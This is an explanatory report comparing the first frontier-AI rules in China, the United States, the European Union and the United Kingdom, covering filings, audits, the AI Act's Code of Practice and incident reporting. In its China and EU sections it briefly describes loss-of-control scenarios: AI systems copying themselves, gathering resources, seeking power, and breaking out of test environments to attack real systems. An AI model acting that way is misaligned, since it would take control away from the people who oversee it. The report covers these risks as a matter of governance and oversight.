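# The first rules for frontier AI in China, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom: what they cover and what they leave out

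## What is frontier AI, and how did governments begin to regulate it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write text and code, answer questions in most fields and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies build them. Many researchers and officials worry that they could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks on a large scale, or that people could lose control of the models. Between 2023 and 2026, China, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom adopted their first rules for these models.

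### Models, developers and tests

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one that learns from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks) whose capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety. The definition includes models not yet known to be dangerous because many of the precautions they proposed have to start before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. That November, governments at an international summit at Bletchley Park in England instead defined the frontier mainly by comparing models with each other. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) included general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026),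 in *Frontier AI Auditing*, defined a frontier model as one that performs no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. Under that definition, a model can stop being a frontier model because better ones have appeared, even if it is no safer than before.

A company cannot tell from any of this in advance whether a law applies to it, and Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their own definition was too imprecise for regulators to use. Legislators have mostly turned to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model, which a developer can estimate before training starts. The EU's strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, while several US state laws and bills set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up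 to June 2026 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Compute is only a proxy for capability. Better data and algorithms can produce the same capability with less compute, so Anderljung and colleagues proposed it only as an initial way to identify relevant models. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by capability, which bears more directly on risk, but nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists.

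The developer, or "provider" in EU law, is the company that trains the model. Brundage and colleagues also count a company that significantly extends someone else's model, for instance by training it further, but not one that only builds a product on top of it.

A developer releases a model when it lets outsiders use it, whether through a chatbot, through a connection for other firms' software or by publishing the trained parameters for anyone to download (an open-weight model). Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company. Engineers might spend months writing the company's software with a model that no customer has used. A release can also be partial. In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic offered its model Mythos only to a limited set of vetted organisations because of the model's skill at finding security vulnerabilities, according to CSIS.

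Evaluations and audits are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. An evaluation usually measures what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that they have found safety problems that the developers then addressed. An audit is an independent check of whether a company's statements are true and whether it meets a given standard. For example, if a developer has promised in its safety framework (the document that sets out how it handles severe risks) to test every model for biological dangers before release, an auditor would read the test records and interview staff to find out whether the tests were done in time. An audit may include evaluations, but neither can replace the other, because a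 model can do well in an evaluation while its developer ignores half of its own framework, and a developer can follow its framework fully and still have a dangerous model.

### Guidelines, voluntary commitments and binding law

A guideline tells companies or regulators what a government expects but sets no penalty for ignoring it. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), for example, the UK government set out five principles, including safety, transparency and accountability, and asked existing regulators to apply them on a "non-statutory basis".

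A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make. Twenty leading AI companies have signed the May 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a pledge to withhold models that pose unacceptable risks. CSIS observes that Anthropic's restraint with Mythos was consistent with the pledge, but no authority could have compelled it, and another company might have decided otherwise.

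Binding law creates duties that an authority can enforce. China's rules for generative AI services and the EU AI Act belong here.

Several instruments do not fit neatly into these categories. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it describes in detail how developers can meet compulsory duties under the AI Act. A US executive order directs federal agencies and can reach companies through powers that Congress has already granted, but the next president can revoke the order unilaterally. A document's force therefore depends less on its label than on whether anyone can require a developer to act, and for how long.

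### The first instruments, 2023 and 2024

The UK government presented its white paper to Parliament on 29 March 2023, four months after the launch of ChatGPT. Ministers argued that rushing to legislate would place undue burdens on businesses, but they left open the option of imposing a legal duty on regulators later. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, went further that year and advocated licences for powerful models. In July, Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called industry self-regulation an important first step that would need government enforcement.

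China issued binding rules the same month. On 10 July 2023, seven government departments led by the Cyberspace Administration of China published the Interim Measures, a set of rules for generative AI services. Companies had to comply from 15 August, as Conventus Law (2023) reported. The measures apply to services for the public within Chinese territory, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*.

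On 30 October 2023, US President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. A later order revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. CSIS finds that the compute threshold in Biden's order served as a benchmark for the EU's negotiators and remains the reference point for most US state bills.

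Two days after Biden's signature, about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. On the first day, 1 November, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The governments acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and said their developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration sets no deadlines or enforceable duties, and it names no one to carry out inspections.

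A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the chair, lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The list does not include China or any Chinese company. The participants agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models for risks to national security and society, before and after deployment, with governments playing a growing role. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to carry out such tests.

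Participants at the summit already saw much of what was missing. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. One proposal was that governments test models early in training runs rather than only around release. Another was that in some circumstances they treat a model as dangerous until its developer proves it safe. Participants discussed military use, but it was not the main subject on either day. They deferred the more ambitious ideas to later summits.

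The EU was already negotiating its AI Act when ChatGPT appeared, and in 2023 it hurried to add rules for generative models. The act became law in June 2024. It places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and heavier ones on developers of the most capable models.

### The judgement of May 2024

A month before the EU act became law, the journal *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a short paper by 25 researchers. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; the psychologist Daniel Kahneman; and scholars from Chinese, European and North American universities. Bengio was by then also leading the international scientific report on AI safety that governments had agreed to support at Bletchley.

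The authors welcomed what China, the US, the EU and the UK had done so far, citing the Interim Measures, the executive order, a January 2024 version of the AI Act, the UK white paper and the Bletchley Declaration. They called these measures important initial steps towards developer accountability, third-party audits and industry standards, among other things. But they also said that adherence was often voluntary, that geographic scope was narrow, and that the rules excluded military systems and systems still in research and development.

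The paper makes all four claims in two sentences and does not support them with a clause-by-clause reading of the texts. The 2023 documents do support them in places. The British principles had no statutory force, the Chinese measures concerned services to the public within China, and the Bletchley plan had testing begin shortly before release. "Often voluntary" fairly describes the set as a whole, though not the Chinese measures. "Limited geographic scope" is the vaguest of the four, since it could mean that each rule stops at a border or that most countries had no rule at all.

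The paper's larger criticism was that governance plans "fall critically short in view of the rapid progress in AI capabilities". Investment in training the leading models was tripling every year, and technology companies had the cash to scale up their latest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Safety research made up an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications. The paper argued that existing initiatives lacked the institutions to prevent recklessness and barely addressed autonomous systems, which pursue goals and act in the world without step-by-step instructions. It warned that without stronger rules, companies and militaries would be tempted to cut corners on safety to stay ahead of their rivals.

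Their main proposal was for duties that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Strict requirements apply at once if progress is fast and relax if it slows. The proposal is attractive partly because people who disagree about how soon dangerous systems will arrive can still agree on it politically, since those who expect slow progress should also expect the strict requirements not to take effect.

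Bengio and colleagues objected to policies that only require companies to report the results of "voluntary or underspecified" evaluations shortly before deployment, citing the US order and the EU act. They argued that regulators should require developers to admit outside auditors from the start of a model's development. The auditors would work on site and have "white-box" access, meaning they could examine the model's inner workings as well as its answers. They would also be able to train the model further, which matters because a model that lacks a dangerous ability in one test may show it in a slightly different setting or after later improvements. Bengio and colleagues stressed that evaluations can demonstrate a danger but cannot reliably rule one out.

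For the same reason, they wanted to shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. Regulation of aviation and medical devices already works this way. Governments would set the limits, employ experts to examine the argument and hold developers liable if its claims later proved false. For exceptionally capable systems, they wanted states to be ready to license development, to halt it, and to require security strong enough to keep out state-level hackers. They also asked for incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and monitoring of supercomputer use. Until such laws existed, they wanted companies to publish "if-then" commitments, each tying a specific safety measure to a specific dangerous capability, and to let outsiders scrutinise them.

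A duty that depends on capability takes effect only if someone detects the capability, but this programme described current tests as unreliable for that purpose. It therefore called for large safety margins until the tests improve. Legislators who preferred compute thresholds accepted a cruder measure because they could apply it before training began. British ministers had raised a more basic objection, that rigid early legislation could hold back innovation and leave the government slower to respond as the technology changed.

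The paper's conclusion applies to the rules as they stood in spring 2024, when no US state had a frontier AI law. California's governor vetoed a frontier AI bill that September and signed a less strict one a year later.

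## What do China's rules require of AI developers?

Chinese law regulates AI mainly as a service to the public. Before a company opens a chatbot to users in mainland China, it usually has to complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. After that, it is responsible for what the chatbot generates. These duties are binding and officials enforce them, but they mostly concern illegal content, personal data and fraud. Chinese documents on catastrophic risks, such as an AI system escaping human control, came later, and few of them are binding.

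### Whom the Interim Measures bind, and to what

The central text is still the Interim Measures of July 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, according to the unofficial translation in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). Letting other companies' software use a model through an application programming interface (API) also counts as offering a service. Under the Measures, a "provider" is whoever offers the service, whether or not it trained the model. A start-up that builds a tutoring app on another company's model is therefore a provider with its own duties, while a laboratory that trains a powerful model but never offers it to the public is not.

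Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. They must not generate material that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene or false. They must also take measures against discrimination when they design algorithms, choose training data and run the service.

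Under Article 9, a provider bears the responsibility of a producer of online content, so it cannot treat a chatbot's answer as the work of the user who typed the question. If the provider discovers illegal output, it must stop and remove the output, correct the model (for instance by further training) and report the matter to the authorities. If users use the service illegally, the provider must warn them, restrict their use or cut them off, and it must also keep the records and report the matter.

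When training a model, providers must use data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have consent or another legal basis for using any personal information. They must also take "effective measures" to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. If people label the data by hand, the provider must write clear rules for them, train them and check samples of their work. During an inspection, officials can require the provider to explain where the data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works.

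Article 17 also requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing, which is an entry in a government register, for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". That phrase comes from earlier internet rules and refers to services that could shape what many people think or do. The algorithm register comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022, as 解, 任 and 周 explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a survey of Chinese AI rules for the law firm Han Kun.

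### One chatbot from application to launch

The Measures do not name the generative AI service filing, the procedure that matters most to companies today. The CAC uses this filing to implement Article 17, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a consultancy's guide for foreign companies. Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to launch it as a public chatbot.

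The company first has to work out which procedure applies. A chatbot for its own staff would need none. A chatbot that directly called another company's model would need only a lighter registration with the local branch of the CAC, provided that model had already completed its own filing. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a legal guide to the filing rules, explains that the full filing is normally necessary when a company trains its own model or runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers. Writing prompts for a filed model or connecting it to a document library does not usually change the model's status. Substantial further training can, but no public rule sets how much is needed to make it a new model.

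The Hangzhou company needs the full filing. It applies through its local CAC office and describes the model's origin, the training data, what the service can do, and how it will control content and other risks. Because a public chatbot can influence opinion, the company must also complete the separate security assessment and algorithm filing.

Companies base the tests on *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued in February 2024. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The 2024 text lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of the core socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive fields such as medicine. Companies sample each source of training data before using it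 and reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful. They then build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, ask the model at least 1,000 of them, and need acceptable answers to 90 per cent of those asked.

In two further tests, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of questions that it should not answer and no more than 5 per cent of legitimate questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A company therefore cannot pass simply by making its chatbot avoid politics. Standards with the prefix GB/T are formally recommendations, but a company that ignored this one would have trouble completing its filing. The list of 31 risks has no category for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design biological weapons.

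Once the filing is complete, the company can launch, but it must display the model's name and filing number in the app or on the product page. The number for Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen is ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026). The number for Apple Intelligence, the AI functions on Apple's phones, contains the digits 20250616, but Apple completed that filing only on 8 July 2026. If the digits are a date, as they seem to be in Alibaba's number, Apple waited more than a year, though one foreign company's experience may not be typical.

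After launch, the company also has to label generated content, handle complaints and update the filing if the service changes substantially. The labelling rules have become stricter since 2023. Under measures in force since September 2025, providers must add both a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file's metadata, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a law-firm review of that year's developments.

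By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and local offices had registered another 955 applications built on filed models, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). Ten months earlier, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). These figures count services and applications, not models or companies. They also exclude submissions that the CAC rejected or companies abandoned, which would be better evidence of how strict the review is.

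### How the final text softened the draft

The CAC had published a stricter draft in April 2023. The table compares that draft, as translated in AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with the text that took effect four months later.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Covered | Exempt if the organisation offers no service to the public |
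| Generated content | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Quality of training data | Providers must be able to ensure it | Providers take effective measures to improve it |
| Security assessment | Every service, before it opens to the public | Services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Illegal output | Providers prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Providers correct the model, with no deadline, and report to the authorities |
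| Users' identity | Providers must require real identities | No such duty in the Measures |
| Fines where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The change to the accuracy rule mattered a great deal to developers because the draft, read literally, would have put every chatbot in breach. Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, and no company knew how to prevent this completely. The final text requires only that developers make an effort to ensure accuracy. Han Kun (2023), comparing the two versions for clients, highlighted the final text's narrower scope, which excludes research and internal use.

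The final text also supports the industry more than the draft did. It commits regulators to "tolerant and cautious" supervision that varies with the type of service, and it calls for shared computing infrastructure, public training data and home-grown chips. Dropping the 100,000 yuan fine did little to weaken enforcement, because a large technology company could easily have paid it and officials kept the power to suspend a service. New provisions require companies to report illegal output to the authorities and allow officials to block foreign services that break the rules.

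### Do these rules help the industry more than they restrain it?

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks outsiders have paid too much attention to the restrictions. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024), she argues that much of the laws' effect comes from their "expressive" powers, meaning what they communicate rather than whom they punish. They signal to companies, investors and local officials that Beijing wants a strong AI industry, and they help those groups coordinate their efforts. In her view, the Interim Measures and various local AI laws offer the Chinese public little protection. According to the University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*, she sees a danger that top policymakers may recognise the harm only when it is too late to reverse, because the government is rallying the whole of society to push AI forward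 without necessarily taking effective precautions.

The changes from the draft to the final text and the growth of the register both fit her argument well. The register added 446 services in 2025 alone, so the system is not keeping many ordinary products off the market.

Early enforcement was mild. In July 2024 the Chongqing authorities summoned the operators of two websites that offered generative AI without a security assessment or a filing, and ordered them to stop the service. In June 2025 the Shanghai branch of the CAC summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with fictional characters, because the characters were producing vulgar content. It ordered the company to review content properly and protect minors. Mondaq's review of 2025, which describes these cases, finds that penalties across the country focused on content and missing filings. Officials acted on a larger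 scale through platforms, and the same review reports that by June 2025, 15 websites and platforms under the guidance of the Shanghai authorities had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents and acted against more than 1,400 accounts.

Enforcement has since become much heavier. In April 2026 the CAC started a national campaign against abuses of AI applications and made missing filings and registrations a priority of its first phase. By the end of that phase, according to Mondaq's filing guide, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content. The guide also describes a company that built a question-and-answer function on a filed model and assumed that the model's filing covered it, but the local regulator made the company complete the procedure itself. The campaign total does not separate products that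 lacked a filing from those that generated pornography or fraud, or operators that closed from those that corrected their paperwork.

Developers can also face criminal prosecution. People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* reported that a Shanghai court sentenced two people to prison, one to four years and the other to 18 months, for developing an AI app that produced obscene content for profit. Both appealed.

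On 6 December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security published the results of inspections of AI models and services that had already completed a filing or registration. More than 60 per cent of the companies inspected had problems with the origin, labelling or use of their training data, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. Leading developers left the vetting and training of outside data labellers entirely to contractors without supervising it, although the Interim Measures require providers to train labellers. Over 200 services lacked documents that China's general cybersecurity scheme requires. The bureau warned that a filing is required to enter the market but does not prove that a service is safe. It also thought that most operators concentrated on stopping models from producing unacceptable statements and had too little control over data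 and outputs.

Zhang's claim that the rules offer little protection looks too strong now that officials remove products by the thousand, though she wrote before most of this happened. The cases do support a narrower version of her claim, because they concern unlawful content, missing paperwork, data and ordinary cybersecurity, and none involves officials delaying or withdrawing a leading model because of what it might be capable of. The police findings also suggest that data problems the Measures directly address can persist through the filing process. China restrains AI companies quite firmly where their products affect public order, but has left them much more freedom to build powerful models.

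### What addresses catastrophic risk?

No duty in the Interim Measures depends on a model's capability or training compute. A small image generator and one of the country's most capable language models face the same basic rules if both are available to the public. The Chinese government has so far relied mainly on guidance to address the most severe dangers.

The AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 under the CAC's direction, was the first Chinese framework to include an explicit scenario in which people lose control of AI. In that scenario, which the framework said could not be ruled out, future systems might obtain outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and seek power. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that an expanded version, released in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden,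 unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before such a system began to gather resources. The new version also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the regulator's website linked to human survival. The framework is not binding, so developers cannot be fined for ignoring it. Its effect depends on whether officials turn its principles into standards and laws.

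In December 2024, seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary AI Safety Commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with government backing. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them (red-teaming), protect data and infrastructure, be more open about safety, and support research on frontier risks. These commitments are weaker than the Seoul commitments in an important respect, because the signatories did not promise to define an unacceptable level of risk in advance and withhold a model that exceeds it.

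The amended Cybersecurity Law, binding national legislation in force since 1 January 2026, now has an article on AI. According to People's Daily Online, the AI article covers support for basic research, better ethics rules, closer risk monitoring and stronger safety oversight. It sets tasks for the state but gives developers no specific duty to test a model or stop training it. Regulators who want to write such duties may later be able to use it as a legal basis.

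Rules on human-like AI services, which the CAC and four other agencies issued on 10 April 2026, are also binding. They took effect in July (Merits & Tree, *人工智能月刊*, 2026). They cover services that simulate a person and offer sustained emotional interaction, such as an AI companion that a user talks to every evening for months. A University of Cologne blog post explains that regulators now treat emotional dependence as a separate category of risk. The rules give users a kind of protection that was missing when Zhang wrote, but they apply to even the country's most capable model only if someone offers it as a companion.

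Existing plans for emergencies have a similar focus. In September 2025, TC260 published a guide that sorts security incidents in generative AI services into four levels. Mondaq's review of 2025 gives serious breaches of socialist values and large data leaks as examples of incidents that count as at least "relatively major". Under the guide, a provider has to report these at once if they happen five times within 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or could have a harmful effect on society. A dangerous act by an AI system might meet the last test, but the examples suggest that the drafters were thinking mainly of prohibited content and data leaks. The guide is not binding, but a separate CAC regulation on cybersecurity incidents is, and it generally gives network operators four hours to report the more serious ones.

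Ethics review could apply to more of the development process. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments invited comments on draft rules that would require a second review, by outside experts, for a list of AI projects. The list included research and development on systems that merge humans with machines, steer public opinion or make highly autonomous decisions.

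In May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents, which can plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. It calls for developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and for users to keep the final decision. It describes these aims in general terms and sets no test for whether a developer has met them. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety group Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. If officials finish the standard, Chinese developers would have a binding duty that deals directly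 with loss of control.

The authorities are also developing ways to measure the risks. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, July 2026) describes a state-led project to build a common safety test for large models, and mentions concerns about data leaks and false answers. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, was more worried about capabilities. On 1 September, she called for particular vigilance over frontier models that break out of their test environments and attack real systems.

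### The national AI law

China still had no national AI law as of 4 November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, had promised in its 2026 legislative plan to speed up comprehensive AI legislation. But none of the 14 draft laws the plan scheduled for submission to the national legislature was about AI, as the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) shows.

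In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. The controls would apply directly to advanced models, but they are meant to keep sensitive technology from leaving the country and would not require developers to show that a model is safe to use in China.

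The clearest sign of what may come next came at a press conference on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, announced faster work on a basic AI law, with safety standards and ethical guidelines for a system's whole life. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* reports that the standards would run from development to operation, so they could close the largest gap in the Interim Measures. Wang also said that developers and operators must manage risks better and be open about safety hazards, incidents and vulnerabilities. To make compliance easier, he offered companies transition periods, detailed guidance and trial schemes in individual industries. The government also intends to keep encouraging open models until at least 2030.

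## What does the EU AI Act require of the most capable models?

Chinese regulators deal mainly with the company that offers a chatbot to the public, but the EU AI Act also places duties on the company that trained the model behind it. Every developer of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into their products) must document the model and respect copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also look for ways their models could cause large-scale harm, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties are binding, but most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.

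### Duties for all models and for the most capable

Article 53 sets out the duties for developers of all general-purpose models, and a question-and-answer page from the European Commission summarises them. A developer must write technical documentation and show it to regulators on request. It must also tell companies that build on its model, such as a bank making a customer-service assistant, what the model can and cannot do. The developer also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from part of Article 53, but they still have to publish the training summary, according to a Commission notice.

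The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the act's term for large-scale harm that may come from the most capable general-purpose models. Examples include chemical, biological or nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models itself.

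Under Article 52, the developer of such a model has to notify the Commission. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. Article 55 does not specify which tests a developer should run, how much risk is acceptable, or how many days a company has to report an incident.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models first made available in the EU on or after that date. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. These older models include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the experts who drafted the Code's safety rules named in July 2025 as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. The later deadline will matter less as newer models replace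 them.

### One developer from safety framework to release

The Code of Practice gives detail that Article 55 leaves out. Independent experts wrote it at the request of the Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only developers of models with systemic risk need the last. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" that a developer has met its legal obligations.

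The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute has put online with a statement by the chairs who led the drafting, contains ten commitments. A company that has signed the Code and is training a model above the compute threshold must finalise its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. Within five business days of finalising the framework, it must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

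The framework must set trigger points for quick tests during development, such as every month or every time training compute doubles. It must also name the people responsible for each part of risk management and state when the company expects to have a model more dangerous than any it has built so far.

The central part of the framework is a set of risk tiers. For each main risk, the company defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each level would require. For biological weapons, the lowest tier might contain models that only repeat textbook knowledge. A middle tier might be for models that help trained scientists solve laboratory problems, and the top tier for models that could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus.

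Suppose tests put the new model in the middle tier. The company needs the safeguards it planned for that tier, such as filters that block dangerous answers or access only for vetted users. It must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin in case the tests missed an ability or users find a way around the filters. If the risk is too high, the company must hold the model back or restrict it, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. The risk must also be acceptable for further development and use of the model.

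The Code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. The company must justify its risk tiers, but the Code sets no maximum probability of a disaster. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore set different limits and both follow the Code, provided that the AI Office accepted their reasoning. Bengio and colleagues argued in their 2024 paper in *Science* that governments should set these limits.

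The company presents its reasoning to the AI Office in a model report, which is close to the safety case that Bengio and colleagues proposed. The report explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions they would no longer be. It contains the results of the relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each. It also compares the risks with and without safeguards, describes protections against theft, and outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. It includes any available reports from outside evaluators.

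The company must send the AI Office its model report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits a shorter interim version without delay. The company does not need official approval to release the model, so the public may be using it before anyone at the AI Office has read the full report. The company must update the report if something undermines the report's reasoning, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. For its most capable models, it generally has to send an update at least every six months. Under the Code, the company does not have to publish its full framework or reports, only summaries where necessary.

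Other commitments concern security and the company's organisation. The company must decide which attackers, including its own employees, it is defending the model against, and protect the model accordingly. This duty does not apply if a more capable model is already available for anyone to download, because an attacker would then gain little by stealing the weaker one. A large company can meet the organisational commitment by, for example, having a senior executive who does not also run research or products monitor risk.

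### How quickly must a developer report an incident?

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code sets four deadlines for these reports, depending on the type of harm.

| First report due within | What the model led to, directly or indirectly |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model (or a model copying itself out) |
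| 10 days | A person's death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights |

The reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. If a cyberattack permanently cuts off a city's electricity on Monday and the developer finds out on Thursday that its model took part, the first report is due by Saturday. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The deadline is longer for deaths than for cyberattacks, perhaps because an attack can spread to other victims while officials wait.

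The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and how the developer is responding. An analysis of the causes can follow later. Until the incident is resolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks. It then submits a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

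These deadlines help only if companies agree on what is serious enough to report. The law firm Latham & Watkins cites the incident-reporting criteria as one question the Code leaves open. A company that wants to avoid attention could argue that a break-in by its model was not a "serious" breach.

### Who signed, and what must the others prove?

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Most of the 21 are smaller firms, such as Aleph Alpha in Germany and LINAGORA in France, and many of them may never build a model with systemic risk. When the chairs wrote the safety chapter, they assumed it would concern only 5 to 15 developers.

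Meta has refused to sign any part of the Code. TechInformed reported that no Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, and the Commission's September 2026 list does not include DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Refusing to sign does not exempt a company from the act. Like Google, Meta has to evaluate any of its models with systemic risk, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but it has to show in its own way that its methods are good enough. The Commission also expects xAI to demonstrate by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Companies that decline to sign lose the legal certainty that signatories have, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*.

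The Code is legally voluntary, but the Commission treats signatories differently from other companies. For signatories, it concentrates on checking whether they follow the Code, according to the Commission's invitation to sign. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detailed answers, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

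### What do companies object to?

Meta objected that the Code is too restrictive and leads Europe "down the wrong path". TechInformed also reports that xAI criticised the parts it rejected as "overreach". Latham & Watkins makes the more specific criticism that the Code's detailed guidance on how companies should organise compliance and audits may conflict with the way they already work and divide responsibility.

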